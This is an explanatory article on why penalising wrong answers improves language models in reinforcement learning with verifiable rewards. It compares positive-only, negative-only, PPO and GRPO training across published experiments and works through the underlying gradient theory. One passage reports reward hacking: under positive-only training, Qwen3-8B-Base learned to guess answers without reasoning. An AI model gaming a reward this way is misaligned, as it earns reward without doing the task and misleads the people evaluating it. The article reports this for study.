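# Why penalising bad outputs works in fine-tuning language models, and why no single theory explains it

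## How a language model is trained on good and bad outputs

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pretraining) and then adjust it for particular purposes (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning can raise the probability of outputs that a person or a program judged good, or lower the probability of outputs judged bad. An update that penalises a bad output in this way is called a negative signal. Developers use negative signals to train reasoning models, to train models on human preferences and to try to make models forget something. Researchers have found that a model can get better at mathematics when its only updates are penalties on its wrong answers, but they do not agree on why.

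### From logits to the probability of an answer

The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a fragment of a word. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With z(v) for the logit of token v, the probability of v is

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. The probabilities sum to one, so a token can only gain probability if other tokens lose it. To generate text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

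The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If each token in a 500-token answer has a probability of 0.99, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.7%. Training therefore works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, so an update on an answer is a sum of updates on its tokens.

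### What one update does to the logits

Most of the theory in this field rests on one derivative. Suppose that the model sampled token y, and that training is to make y more likely. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

log p(y) = z(y) − log Σ exp(z(u)).

Now differentiate with respect to the logit of some token v. The first term contributes 1 if v is y and 0 otherwise. The second contributes exp(z(v)) divided by the sum, which is p(v) again. So the derivative of log p(y) with respect to z(v) is

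1 − p(y) if v is y, and −p(v) if v is any other token.

In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) write the gradient of the target token's log-probability with respect to the logits as a vector with a one for the target token y and zeros elsewhere, minus the model's probabilities. Rewarding y raises its logit and lowers every other logit, with the likeliest tokens lowered most. Penalising y multiplies the vector by −1, so the logit of y falls in proportion to 1 − p(y), and every other logit rises in proportion to its token's current probability.

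A model completing "The capital of Australia is" has three candidates: Sydney with probability 0.6, Canberra with 0.3 and Melbourne with 0.1. If it samples Sydney and is penalised, the logits change by −0.4 for Sydney, +0.3 for Canberra and +0.1 for Melbourne. These changes always sum to zero. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. If the model had instead sampled Canberra and been rewarded, a step of the same size would have raised Canberra's probability from 0.3 to 0.59.

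Training changes the network's weights, and a single weight affects the logits of many tokens in many contexts. An update on one answer therefore also changes the probabilities of other answers. The calculation does not describe these effects because it treats each logit as if training could change it independently.

### Supervised fine-tuning, rewards and the policy gradient

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect good answers and train the model to give them a higher probability. Every token of every answer counts equally, and the update is the derivative above with a plus sign.

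Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own answers. The model (in this role, the policy) samples an answer y, and a person, a program or another model assigns it a number r(y), the reward. The aim is to maximise the average reward, Σ p(y) r(y). The derivative of p(y) equals p(y) times the derivative of log p(y), so the gradient of the average reward is itself an average over sampled answers:

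average of r(y) × (gradient of log p(y)).

REINFORCE, the simplest form of the policy gradient, samples an answer from the model, scores it, and takes the supervised training step for that answer multiplied by the score. A positive score trains the model to imitate the answer, as in ordinary supervised training, a score of zero produces no update, and a negative score penalises the answer.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), by Zhihong Shao and colleagues, describes many training methods by their source of data and the coefficient that multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability. In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is always 1. Rejection sampling fine-tuning samples answers from the model and trains only on the correct ones, so wrong answers have a coefficient of 0. Reinforcement learning allows negative coefficients. In the paper's experiments on a model with 1.3 billion parameters,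 a method with negative coefficients did better than a version of rejection sampling fine-tuning that trained on freshly sampled answers. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the negative coefficients, because the better method also used a learned reward model to grade answers, while rejection sampling fine-tuning gave all correct answers the same weight.

Training algorithms seldom use the raw reward. They subtract a reference value, called the baseline, to make the gradient estimate less noisy. The result is called the advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning it did better than expected, and less likely if its advantage is negative. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network, the value function, which Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human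 Feedback* (2025) defines as the expected reward from a given point in the text onward. This network is often about as large as the model itself, and is hard to train when the reward arrives only at the last token.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does not need a separate value model to estimate the baseline. For each question, the model samples a group of answers (64 in the original experiments), and the group's mean reward is the baseline. An answer's advantage is its reward minus that mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and is right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Without the baseline, the wrong answers would have no effect,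 because their reward is zero. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Data are on-policy when the current model sampled them, and off-policy when they come from an older model or a fixed dataset. The difference matters because training changes the answers a model gives. *DeepSeekMath* compared rejection sampling fine-tuning on answers from the starting model with the same method on answers from the current model. The two versions performed similarly early in training, when the models were still nearly the same, but the on-policy version performed better later.

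Most reinforcement learning for language models is slightly off-policy, because it is more efficient to sample a large batch and make several updates from it. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that GRPO corrects for this by multiplying the advantage at each token by a ratio, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. PPO and GRPO also clip this ratio, commonly at 0.8 and 1.2. With these limits, once a penalised token's probability has fallen by a fifth, its penalty has no further effect on updates from that batch.

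### Entropy and pass@k

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability across the possible next tokens. It is −Σ p(v) log p(v), where p(v) is the probability of token v. Using natural logarithms, four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39. If one of the four has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. Training that keeps reinforcing the same few answers drives entropy towards zero.

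Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It measures the benefit of varied answers by how many problems the model solves. Chen, Tworek and colleagues used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) to test Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained to write programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each.

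Drawing exactly k answers per problem and counting successes gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k answers contains no correct one. With n = 4, c = 1 and k = 2 there are six possible pairs, three of which miss the correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The obvious shortcut takes the success rate of 1/4 and computes 1 − (3/4)², which is 0.44. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased. The reported score is the average of the estimate over all problems.

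A model's pass@k for large k can fall even when its pass@1 does not. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has a pass@1 of 0.5 and a pass@2 of 0.75. If training makes it always solve one problem and never solve the other, pass@1 stays at 0.5 but pass@2 falls to 0.5. Sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens the distribution each token is drawn from, can also affect the two scores differently. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

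### Where negative signals occur

Welleck and colleagues developed unlikelihood training, an early example, to stop language models from repeating themselves. At each step they listed tokens to discourage, such as those that had already appeared in the text, and added the term −log(1 − p(c)) to the loss for each such token c. The push on the logit of c is proportional to p(c), so it shrinks as the token becomes less likely. A sign-reversed log-probability, by contrast, pushes almost at full strength on a token whose probability is already near zero. On Wikipedia text, with the model always choosing its most likely token, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 44% to 6%, compared with 0.6% in human text. The penalty was always combined with ordinary training on real text, which taught the model which tokens to produce instead.

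Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a human judgement of which is better. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward model to the judgements and then trains the language model against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive a loss that applies to the language model directly. With p for the model in training, q for a frozen reference copy, w for the preferred answer and l for the rejected one, it is

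−log σ(β log(p(w)/q(w)) − β log(p(l)/q(l))),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the reference copy holds the model back. The gradient has one term that raises the log-probability of w and one that lowers that of l, with a shared weight. The weight is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the ranking improves; when Rafailov and colleagues removed it, the model could degenerate. Since the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, it does not fix the probability of either. DPO normally runs on a fixed dataset, and so its penalties fall on answers that the current model may no longer give.

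Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with an automatic check. A verifier marks each output right or wrong by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running a program against tests. The model is then trained on these marks with PPO or GRPO. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual GRPO set-up, in which an answer equivalent to the reference earns 1 and any other earns 0. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, use +1 and −1 instead, which lets them split the objective in two and train on correct answers alone (positive-only) or incorrect answers alone (negative-only). Every token in an answer gets the same reward in this scheme, so when a solution goes wrong in its last line, the correct lines before it are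 penalised too.

RLVR is the cleanest setting for studying penalties because correctness determines the sign of the update. With a learned reward model, as Zhu and colleagues point out, the sign can depend on the other answers in the batch. After normalisation, the update raises the probability of a middling answer in a weak batch and lowers it in a strong one. Their gradient analysis differentiates p(y), whereas the formula above differentiates log p(y), so each term in their analysis has an extra factor of p(y). The loss they trained with divides by the probability under the sampling model, which cancels the extra factor at the first update after sampling, when the model being trained is still identical to the sampling model.

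Unlearning is the attempt to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model, such as private data, copyrighted text or instructions for making weapons, without retraining it from scratch. The simplest method reverses supervised fine-tuning to lower the probability of the text to be forgotten. If this continues for too long, it tends to ruin the model's other abilities too, so later methods use losses whose effect weakens as the text becomes unlikely. Removing the old answer may be enough in unlearning, whereas penalties in RLVR are meant to lead to a better answer.

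### The puzzle

A reward identifies an output the model should produce, while a penalty only rules out one of very many, leaving open what to produce instead. How much a penalty helps depends on the number of alternatives. If four answers are equally likely and one of them is right, ruling out a wrong one raises the chance of the right one from 1/4 to 1/3. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10^470 different answers of 100 tokens, and if they were all equally likely, ruling one out would have no measurable effect.

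The difficulty remains under the softmax formula, because penalising one token pushes up the others in proportion to their current probabilities, whether they are right or wrong. In the Australian example, the penalty on Sydney helped Canberra more than Melbourne only because the model already gave Canberra a higher probability. If Melbourne had been more probable, the same penalty would have helped it more than Canberra. The verifier's mark would be the same in both cases. Yet training that only penalises wrong answers can improve a model's reasoning about as much as training that rewards correct ones.

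## What training only on wrong answers achieves, and where it fails

The main evidence that penalties alone can improve a model's reasoning comes from Zhu and colleagues. They trained copies of the same model in four ways: on its correct answers only, on its incorrect answers only, on both using PPO, and on both using GRPO. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, penalties alone improved the model almost as much as PPO and GRPO did. In later experiments on other models, penalties alone worked less well and sometimes damaged the model.

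### How the experiment separates rewards from penalties

With rewards of +1 and −1, a model's average reward on a problem is

(sum of p(y) over correct answers y) − (sum of p(y) over incorrect answers y).

Ordinary RLVR maximises the whole expression. Positive-only training maximises the first sum, and negative-only training minimises the second. Zhu and colleagues call the two parts positive and negative sample reinforcement, or PSR and NSR. Each method updates the model on only the correct or only the incorrect sampled answers, so both learn from fewer answers per batch than PPO or GRPO. GRPO ignores a problem when every sampled answer to it is wrong, whereas negative-only training penalises all those answers.

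Zhu and colleagues used two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the smaller, general-purpose Qwen3-4B. They trained both on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students. Each batch contained eight sampled answers to each of 1,024 problems, or 8,192 answers before the program removed those of the unwanted kind.

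The test problems came from MATH's test set and two American mathematics competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC23. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each problem 256 times, so pass@k could be estimated for k up to 256. Qwen3-4B answered each problem 64 times.

The four training runs also differed in other ways. PPO and GRPO included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Zhu and colleagues left it out of the positive-only and negative-only runs, which did better without it. They also didn't subtract the batch's mean reward in those two runs, because doing so would have made every advantage zero. All four objectives included a bonus for high entropy, so the negative-only run wasn't shaped only by penalties for wrong answers, although the bonus had a weight of only 0.0001.

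### Accuracy with one attempt and with many

The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent, were as follows.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC23 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 6.1 | 41.0 | 96.9 | 46.7 | 100.0 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 10.0 | 60.9 | 96.9 | 53.3 | 100.0 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 11.6 | 62.6 | 91.2 | 43.3 | 92.5 |
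| PPO | 76.6 | 8.5 | 62.0 | 96.3 | 43.3 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 95.5 | 50.0 | 97.5 |

With one attempt per MATH problem, negative-only training scored 12.5 points above the base model, compared with 13.4 for PPO and 10.9 for positive-only training. It achieved 93% of PPO's gain without updating on any correct answers.

The methods' results diverge as the number of attempts grows. On MATH, the positive-only model scored higher than the base model with two attempts but lower with four, at 81.6% against 83.7%. It fell behind at eight attempts on AMC23 and at 16 on AIME 2025. GRPO also scored below the base model on MATH from 16 attempts onward, and PPO did from 32. At 256 attempts, the positive-only model scored 5.7 percentage points below the base model on MATH.

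Negative-only training never scored below the base model on any of the three tests. Its lead was clear at moderate numbers of attempts. With eight attempts on AMC23, for example, it solved 83.2% of the problems, compared with 80.9% for PPO and 78.9% for the base model. But on MATH, its lead over the base model had shrunk to 0.1 points by 64 attempts, and the two scores were equal at 128 and 256. Zhu and colleagues describe a consistent improvement at all numbers of attempts, which slightly overstates the MATH results. On MATH, negative-only training made the model more likely to succeed at the first attempt but left the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts about the same.

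Positive-only training was the fastest at first to raise both the share of correct answers in its training batches and accuracy on the MATH test set when the model always chose its most likely token. That accuracy soon levelled off, and the other three methods overtook it. Over the same period, the positive-only model's entropy fell sharply, while the negative-only model's entropy stayed close to that of the base model.

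### How much the test sets can show

Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, and 2.5 on AMC23, which has 40. With 256 answers to each problem, pass@256 is the share of problems that the model solved at least once. On AIME 2025, the base model solved 14 problems, the negative-only model 16, GRPO 15, and PPO and positive-only training 13 each. A difference of two or three problems is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

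Positive-only training has the higher pass@1 on both small tests, by 1.6 points on AIME 2025 and 1.7 on AMC23. Each gap is smaller than the score for one problem. Random seeds, prompt wording and even hardware can change scores on benchmarks this small by much more.

The MATH test set has 5,000 problems, so its results are more reliable. The 5.7-point gap between negative-only and positive-only training at 256 attempts is 285 problems, far too many to attribute to an unlucky choice of problems. The 1.6-point gap at pass@1 is harder to judge, because Zhu and colleagues give one figure per method and don't report how much it would vary if they repeated the training.

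The sampling temperature may also have worked against positive-only training at large k. Zhu and colleagues sampled every Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer at a temperature of 0.6. Codex did best at a low temperature with one attempt and at a high one with 100, and a higher temperature helps most when a model's distribution has become narrow. Raising the temperature might therefore recover some of the performance that positive-only training lost at 256 attempts, without further training.

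Another difficulty with large k is that the checking program tests only the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as a success, and 256 attempts allow many guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing at random would give a pass@256 of about 23%. Methods that keep a model's answers varied benefit from lucky guesses whether or not the model's reasoning is sound.

### Recovering an ability the model already has

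The result on Qwen3-4B is more lopsided. This model has a thinking mode, in which it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and a non-thinking mode, in which it doesn't. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it in non-thinking mode. They knew the model could do better, because in thinking mode it solved 94.5% of the MATH test problems on the first attempt and 97.8% within 64 attempts.

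After negative-only training, the model in non-thinking mode solved 94.0% of problems on the first attempt and 98.0% within 64 attempts. GRPO reached 93.9% and 98.2%. Both almost exactly matched the model's performance in thinking mode. Positive-only training did not improve the model, and significantly worsened its pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

This is the clearest case in which penalties succeeded and rewards failed, but the model had already learned to reason at length, and training only had to bring out that ability under a different prompt. Zhu and colleagues suggest that positive-only training reinforced what the model already did most often in non-thinking mode, which made the better behaviour even less likely. The result is good evidence that penalties can bring out an existing skill, but much weaker evidence that they can teach a new one.

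### Longer training and other models

When Zhu and colleagues continued negative-only training for hundreds of gradient steps, performance declined noticeably, which did not happen when they mixed in rewards at a tenth of the strength. They conclude that long training may need some positive signal, and suggest using penalties as a warm-up before standard reinforcement learning.

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models and got a different outcome on each. They trained for 300 steps on DAPO-Math, another set of mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem. Their baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that learns from both right and wrong answers. DAPO lets the probability of a token rise further before clipping takes effect, and skips problems on which all the sampled answers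 have the same reward.

One of the three models was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Zhu and colleagues had also used. Positive-only and negative-only training each improved it, but less than the two together. At 32 attempts, the negative-only model was about level with DAPO, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found negative-only training ahead of PPO and GRPO at large k. Tang and colleagues conclude that only certain models show this advantage. Since the model was the same, their result suggests that the advantage also depends on the training set-up.

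The Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions from its much larger reasoning model R1. Training the distilled model on only correct answers or only wrong ones lowered both its average accuracy on AIME problems and the share it solved within 32 attempts, and both kept falling as training went on. Only training on both kinds of answer improved the model steadily. Penalising wrong answers did less harm on the test problems than rewarding correct ones, even though it did worse on the training problems.

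Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model straight from pretraining, failed under both positive-only and negative-only training. Under positive-only training, its reward dropped sharply and then recovered, because the model had learned to guess the answer without reasoning step by step. Tang and colleagues count this as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. Under negative-only training, the reward went up and down without lasting progress, and the model eventually produced garbled text. They attribute this to repeated penalties, which keep moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones become likely enough to appear.

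Tang and colleagues also tracked accuracy on each problem from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 through training. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, more problems gained over ten points of accuracy than lost that much, under both positive-only and negative-only training. On Qwen3-8B-Base, positive-only training lowered accuracy on most problems, and negative-only training left most of them below 10%.

Tang and colleagues used a harsher set-up than Zhu and colleagues, with no entropy bonus and more off-policy training. Zhu and colleagues split each batch into four parts and updated the model on one part at a time. Tang and colleagues split theirs into 16, so the answers used in the last update came from a model 15 updates old. But the set-up cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved under the same conditions, while its distilled descendant, which differs only in the extra fine-tuning, got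 worse.

A mismatch between two programs may have contributed to the instability. Training systems generally use one program to generate answers and another to compute the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Tang and colleagues found that training on wrong answers widened this gap, and that giving those answers more weight widened it further. They warn that a large gap can make training unstable. If the gap caused the garbled text, closing it might prevent some of the failures, but they did not train a model only on wrong answers with the gap removed.

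### Longer answers and unfamiliar phrases

On the distilled DeepSeek model, positive-only training also made answers steadily shorter, while negative-only training made them longer. Tang and colleagues suggest that rewards favour the most efficient route to a correct answer, while penalties suppress mistakes without encouraging brevity, which leaves the model free to try longer chains of reasoning. The reward did not depend on length, so any effect on length must have been indirect. Accuracy still fell under negative-only training, despite the longer answers.

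Tang and colleagues counted n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, to find out whether the models were repeating themselves or trying something new. They defined sharpening as the share of n-grams in each new answer that had already appeared in earlier correct answers, and discovery as the share that had never appeared before. Positive-only training scored highest on sharpening and lowest on discovery, negative-only training did the reverse, and DAPO came in between on both. As training went on, the models reused more of their earlier correct answers and produced fewer new n-grams.

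These measurements bear on a dispute about whether RLVR teaches models anything new. One view is that it only makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and the other is that it can lead to patterns of reasoning the original model would not produce even after many attempts. Tang and colleagues take their results to mean that rewards make existing correct answers more likely, while penalties help models find new reasoning. But new n-grams are not necessarily useful, and garbled text would score high on discovery because it contains many of them. The measure shows that negative-only training moves a model away from its earlier wording, but not whether the new wording contains a new argument or is just noise.

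### Training only on right answers

Positive-only training worked better in some other experiments than it did for Zhu and colleagues. Its simplest form, rejection sampling fine-tuning, was competitive with more complex reinforcement learning on both Qwen and Llama models when the current model generated the answers. It also improved the models faster in the first 100 to 200 iterations.

*Beyond Negative Rollouts* (Xu and Fang, 2026) proposes POPO, a method that trains only on positive rollouts (sampled answers) and performs as well as GRPO or better. On AIME 2025, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, POPO scored 36.67% and GRPO 30.00%, a difference equivalent to two of the 30 problems.

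Positive-only methods train only on correct answers, but they can still make wrong answers less likely, because rewarding one token lowers the logits of all the others.

GRPO's scores on AIME 2025 vary a great deal between papers. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, Zhu and colleagues measured 10.3%, Tang and colleagues 19.3%, and Xu and Fang 30.00%. Tang and colleagues trained on different problems from Zhu and colleagues, and reported the best checkpoint of each run. Such choices affect these scores more than the choice between rewards and penalties does. Scores for positive-only and negative-only training can therefore be meaningfully compared only within a single set-up.

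### Llama, code and agent tasks

Nearly all the tests of negative-only training described so far used Qwen models or a model derived from one. Zhu and colleagues added Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the version of their paper that appeared at NeurIPS 2025. In the abstract, they repeat the claim that negative-only training consistently improves on the base model at every k, and they make no exception for Llama. But according to a summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes, every reinforcement learning method made the Llama model worse, and negative-only training made it worse by the least. The summary gives no scores for Llama. Because the two accounts conflict, Llama does not count as a clear success or a clear failure for negative-only training.

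Experiments with GRPO offer some indirect evidence about Llama. GRPO makes no update on a problem when every sampled answer is wrong. *Don't Waste Mistakes* introduces LENS, which scores wrong answers by how confident the model was in them, so that these problems also produce an update. On MATH, LENS consistently outperformed GRPO with both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-3B, and the gains were largest on the harder problems. Wrong answers can therefore help train a Llama model when training also rewards correct ones.

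The benefit depends on how the method treats wrong answers. In other experiments with Qwen and Llama models, which used a simpler algorithm, penalising the answers to problems where every answer was wrong significantly harmed training. This matters for negative-only training because it penalises every answer to such a problem at full strength. On a hard problem, the answers that gain probability may be no better than the ones that lost it.

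*ResRL*, a method from 2026, extends the evidence beyond mathematics. It is based on the premise that a wrong answer shares much of its content with correct ones. For each token in a wrong answer, the method takes the network's internal representation, removes the part that resembles representations found in correct answers, and uses the remainder to set the strength of the penalty. On mathematics, ResRL outperformed negative-only training by 9.4% in accuracy averaged over 16 samples and by 7.0% in pass@128. It also outperformed strong baselines on average across twelve benchmarks that included programming, agent tasks (carrying out a series of actions) and function calling (operating other software). Because ResRL uses correct answers to decide what to penalise, its success in programming and agent tasks does not show that penalties alone would work there.

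### The finding to be explained

Training only on wrong answers performs about as well as methods that also reward correct ones, under fairly specific conditions. The models are Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode, the task is competition mathematics with automatically checked answers, and training stops before the decline that sets in after hundreds of gradient steps. Here, negative-only training comes within about one point of PPO and GRPO on MATH at pass@1. It also keeps pass@k at or above that of the base model, up to k = 256 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and k = 64 for Qwen3-4B. Positive-only training nearly matches negative-only training at pass@1 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but is far behind at large k, and it does not help on Qwen3-4B.

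With 300 training steps on different problems, penalties alone still helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though less than penalties and rewards together. But penalties alone damaged a further fine-tuned version of that model and made Qwen3-8B-Base produce garbled text. A satisfactory explanation also has to cover why the same kind of update can improve one model and harm a closely related one.

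## Why rewarding and penalising should have the same average effect

Elementary theory predicts that positive-only and negative-only training produce the same model. Every answer is either right or wrong, so lowering the chance of a wrong answer raises the chance of a right one by the same amount. If the model samples new answers for every update, the two methods have the same average update. The differences that Zhu and colleagues measured must therefore come from something other than the average update.

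### One objective written in two ways

For a given problem, let P be the total probability of the right answers and Q the total probability of the wrong ones. Positive-only training maximises P. Negative-only training minimises Q, which is the same as maximising −Q. Since P + Q = 1,

−Q = P − 1.

The objectives P and −Q differ only by a constant, whose gradient is zero. Their gradients are therefore equal for every weight in the network, whatever its architecture, and remain equal after averaging over problems. Ordinary RLVR with rewards of +1 and −1 maximises P − Q, which equals 2P − 1, so its gradient points in the same direction and is twice as large.

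Zhu and colleagues write out both objectives but do not mention that they are equal up to a constant. They explain their results by how a single update changes token probabilities, which does differ between rewarding and penalising. The extra factor of p(y) in their analysis would make the average updates differ too, but their training loss cancels it at the first update on each batch.

The equality holds only if the answers are sampled from the model being trained and the update is the plain gradient of the answer's log-probability, with no clipping or rescaling.

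### An example with four answers

Suppose a model can give four answers to a problem. It gives the right answers, A and B, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and the wrong answers, C and D, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. If each answer is a single token with its own logit, the softmax derivative gives the following updates.

| Sampled answer | Chance | Update | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
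| A (right) | 0.2 | Reward | +0.8 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| B (right) | 0.1 | Reward | −0.2 | +0.9 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| C (wrong) | 0.5 | Penalty | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| D (wrong) | 0.2 | Penalty | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.8 |

Positive-only training uses the first two rows and makes no update when the model samples C or D. Its average effect on A is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 = +0.14. Negative-only training uses the last two rows, and its average effect on A is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = +0.14. The other columns also match, with average updates of +0.07 for B, −0.15 for C and −0.06 for D under both methods.

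Single updates are much less accurate than the average, because their errors cancel only over many samples. For example, rewarding A lowers the logit of B, another right output. Penalising C raises the logit of D, another wrong output, by as much as it raises A's. Penalising D raises C's logit by 0.5, more than it raises the logits of A and B combined.

### Penalties as a choice of baseline

The same equality follows from the theory of baselines. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Without a baseline, REINFORCE updates only on right answers, which makes it positive-only training. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, derives this result in an appendix and equates the method with rejection sampling fine-tuning on the current model's answers. Subtracting a baseline of 1 turns the two rewards into 0 and −1, which gives negative-only training. Other baselines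 give mixtures of the two, apart from an overall scale.

| Method | Right answer | Wrong answer | Equivalent baseline | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | +1 | 0 | 0 | gradient of P |
| Mean reward as baseline | 1 − P | −P | P | gradient of P |
| Rewards of +1 and −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 × gradient of P |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | +0.1 | −1 | 0.91 | 1.1 × gradient of P |
| Negative-only | 0 | −1 | 1 | gradient of P |

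In Weighted-REINFORCE, Zhu and colleagues made rewards a tenth as strong as penalties. On MATH, this method matched PPO's 76.6% at pass@1 and scored 96.7% at pass@256, compared with 91.2% for positive-only training. The average update has the same direction in Weighted-REINFORCE and positive-only training, so its direction cannot explain the gap between them.

To see why a baseline has no effect on average, consider what it adds to the update. A baseline b contributes −b × (gradient of log p(y)) for each sampled answer y. Averaged over the model's own answers, the gradient of log p(y) is

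Σ p(y) × gradient of log p(y) = Σ gradient of p(y) = gradient of 1 = 0.

Adding a constant to every reward trains the model to imitate all its own answers, right and wrong, and on average this does not change the model.

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) gives the proof for language models. The baseline can vary from problem to problem, as long as it doesn't depend on the answer it applies to. GRPO's group mean breaks this condition because it includes the answer's own reward. But the only effect is to multiply the average update by a fixed factor, 7/8 for a group of eight, and a higher learning rate can make up for that.

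GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. *GradAlign* (2026) proves that, with rewards of 0 and 1, this multiplies each problem's average gradient by a positive number, which leaves its direction unchanged. For large groups, the number is about 2 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at a success rate of 5%, so GRPO gives relatively more weight to problems the model nearly always gets right or wrong.

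### Sampling noise and the size of the step

The baseline does affect how much a single update varies around the average. In the four-answer example, the variance of one update, summed over the four logits, is 0.25 for positive-only training and 0.31 for negative-only training. It falls to 0.13 when the baseline is the mean reward, 0.3. The baseline that gives the lowest variance is 0.46, which is above the mean reward. Han and Hu expect this pattern to be common in language models, because longer answers have larger gradients and tend to get higher rewards.

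The two methods are noisy in different situations. If the model gets a problem right 1% of the time, eight samples will all be wrong 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them under positive-only training. When a sample is right, the update is large. Negative-only training makes an update for nearly every sample, but many of these mainly move probability from one wrong answer to another.

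The situation reverses once the model has mastered a problem. Suppose it answers A two-thirds of the time and B the rest, and both are right. The average gradient is now zero under both methods. Negative-only training makes no updates, which Zhu and colleagues regard as a safeguard against overfitting. Positive-only training still updates the model after each answer. Rewarding A raises its logit by 0.33 and lowers B's by as much, while rewarding B raises its logit by 0.67 and lowers A's by as much. These changes average to zero, but the balance between A and B drifts randomly depending on which answers are sampled, and the model may end up heavily favouring one of them.

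Noise can also change the average outcome, because probabilities depend nonlinearly on logits. In the four-answer example, one update of size 1 from one sampled answer raises the chance of a right answer from 0.30 to an average of 0.364 under positive-only training and 0.343 under negative-only training. With an update of size 0.1, the averages are 0.3052 and 0.3050. Making the step ten times smaller makes the gap about a hundred times smaller, so the methods should stay closer together even over ten times as many steps.

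The step size can reverse the effect of a penalty. Penalising D with a step of 0.1 very slightly raises the chance of a right answer, but a step of 1 lowers it to 0.28, because C gains more probability than D loses.

### How baselines affect later samples

Noise matters more when each update affects which answers the model samples next. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that two baselines with equally noisy updates can lead to different final policies. The paper studied bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions, or arms, and receives a reward for each choice. It used the natural policy gradient, which in this setting divides the update for an arm by the arm's probability, so rarely chosen arms get large updates.

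In one experiment, the three arms were worth 1, 0.7 and 0. Chung and colleagues calculated the baseline that minimises the variance, then raised it by 0.5 in some runs and lowered it by 0.5 in others. Both changes increase the variance by the same amount. With the lower baseline, the policy quickly settled on one arm, which in some runs was the arm worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, every run they plotted ended at the best arm, although some may have taken longer to get there.

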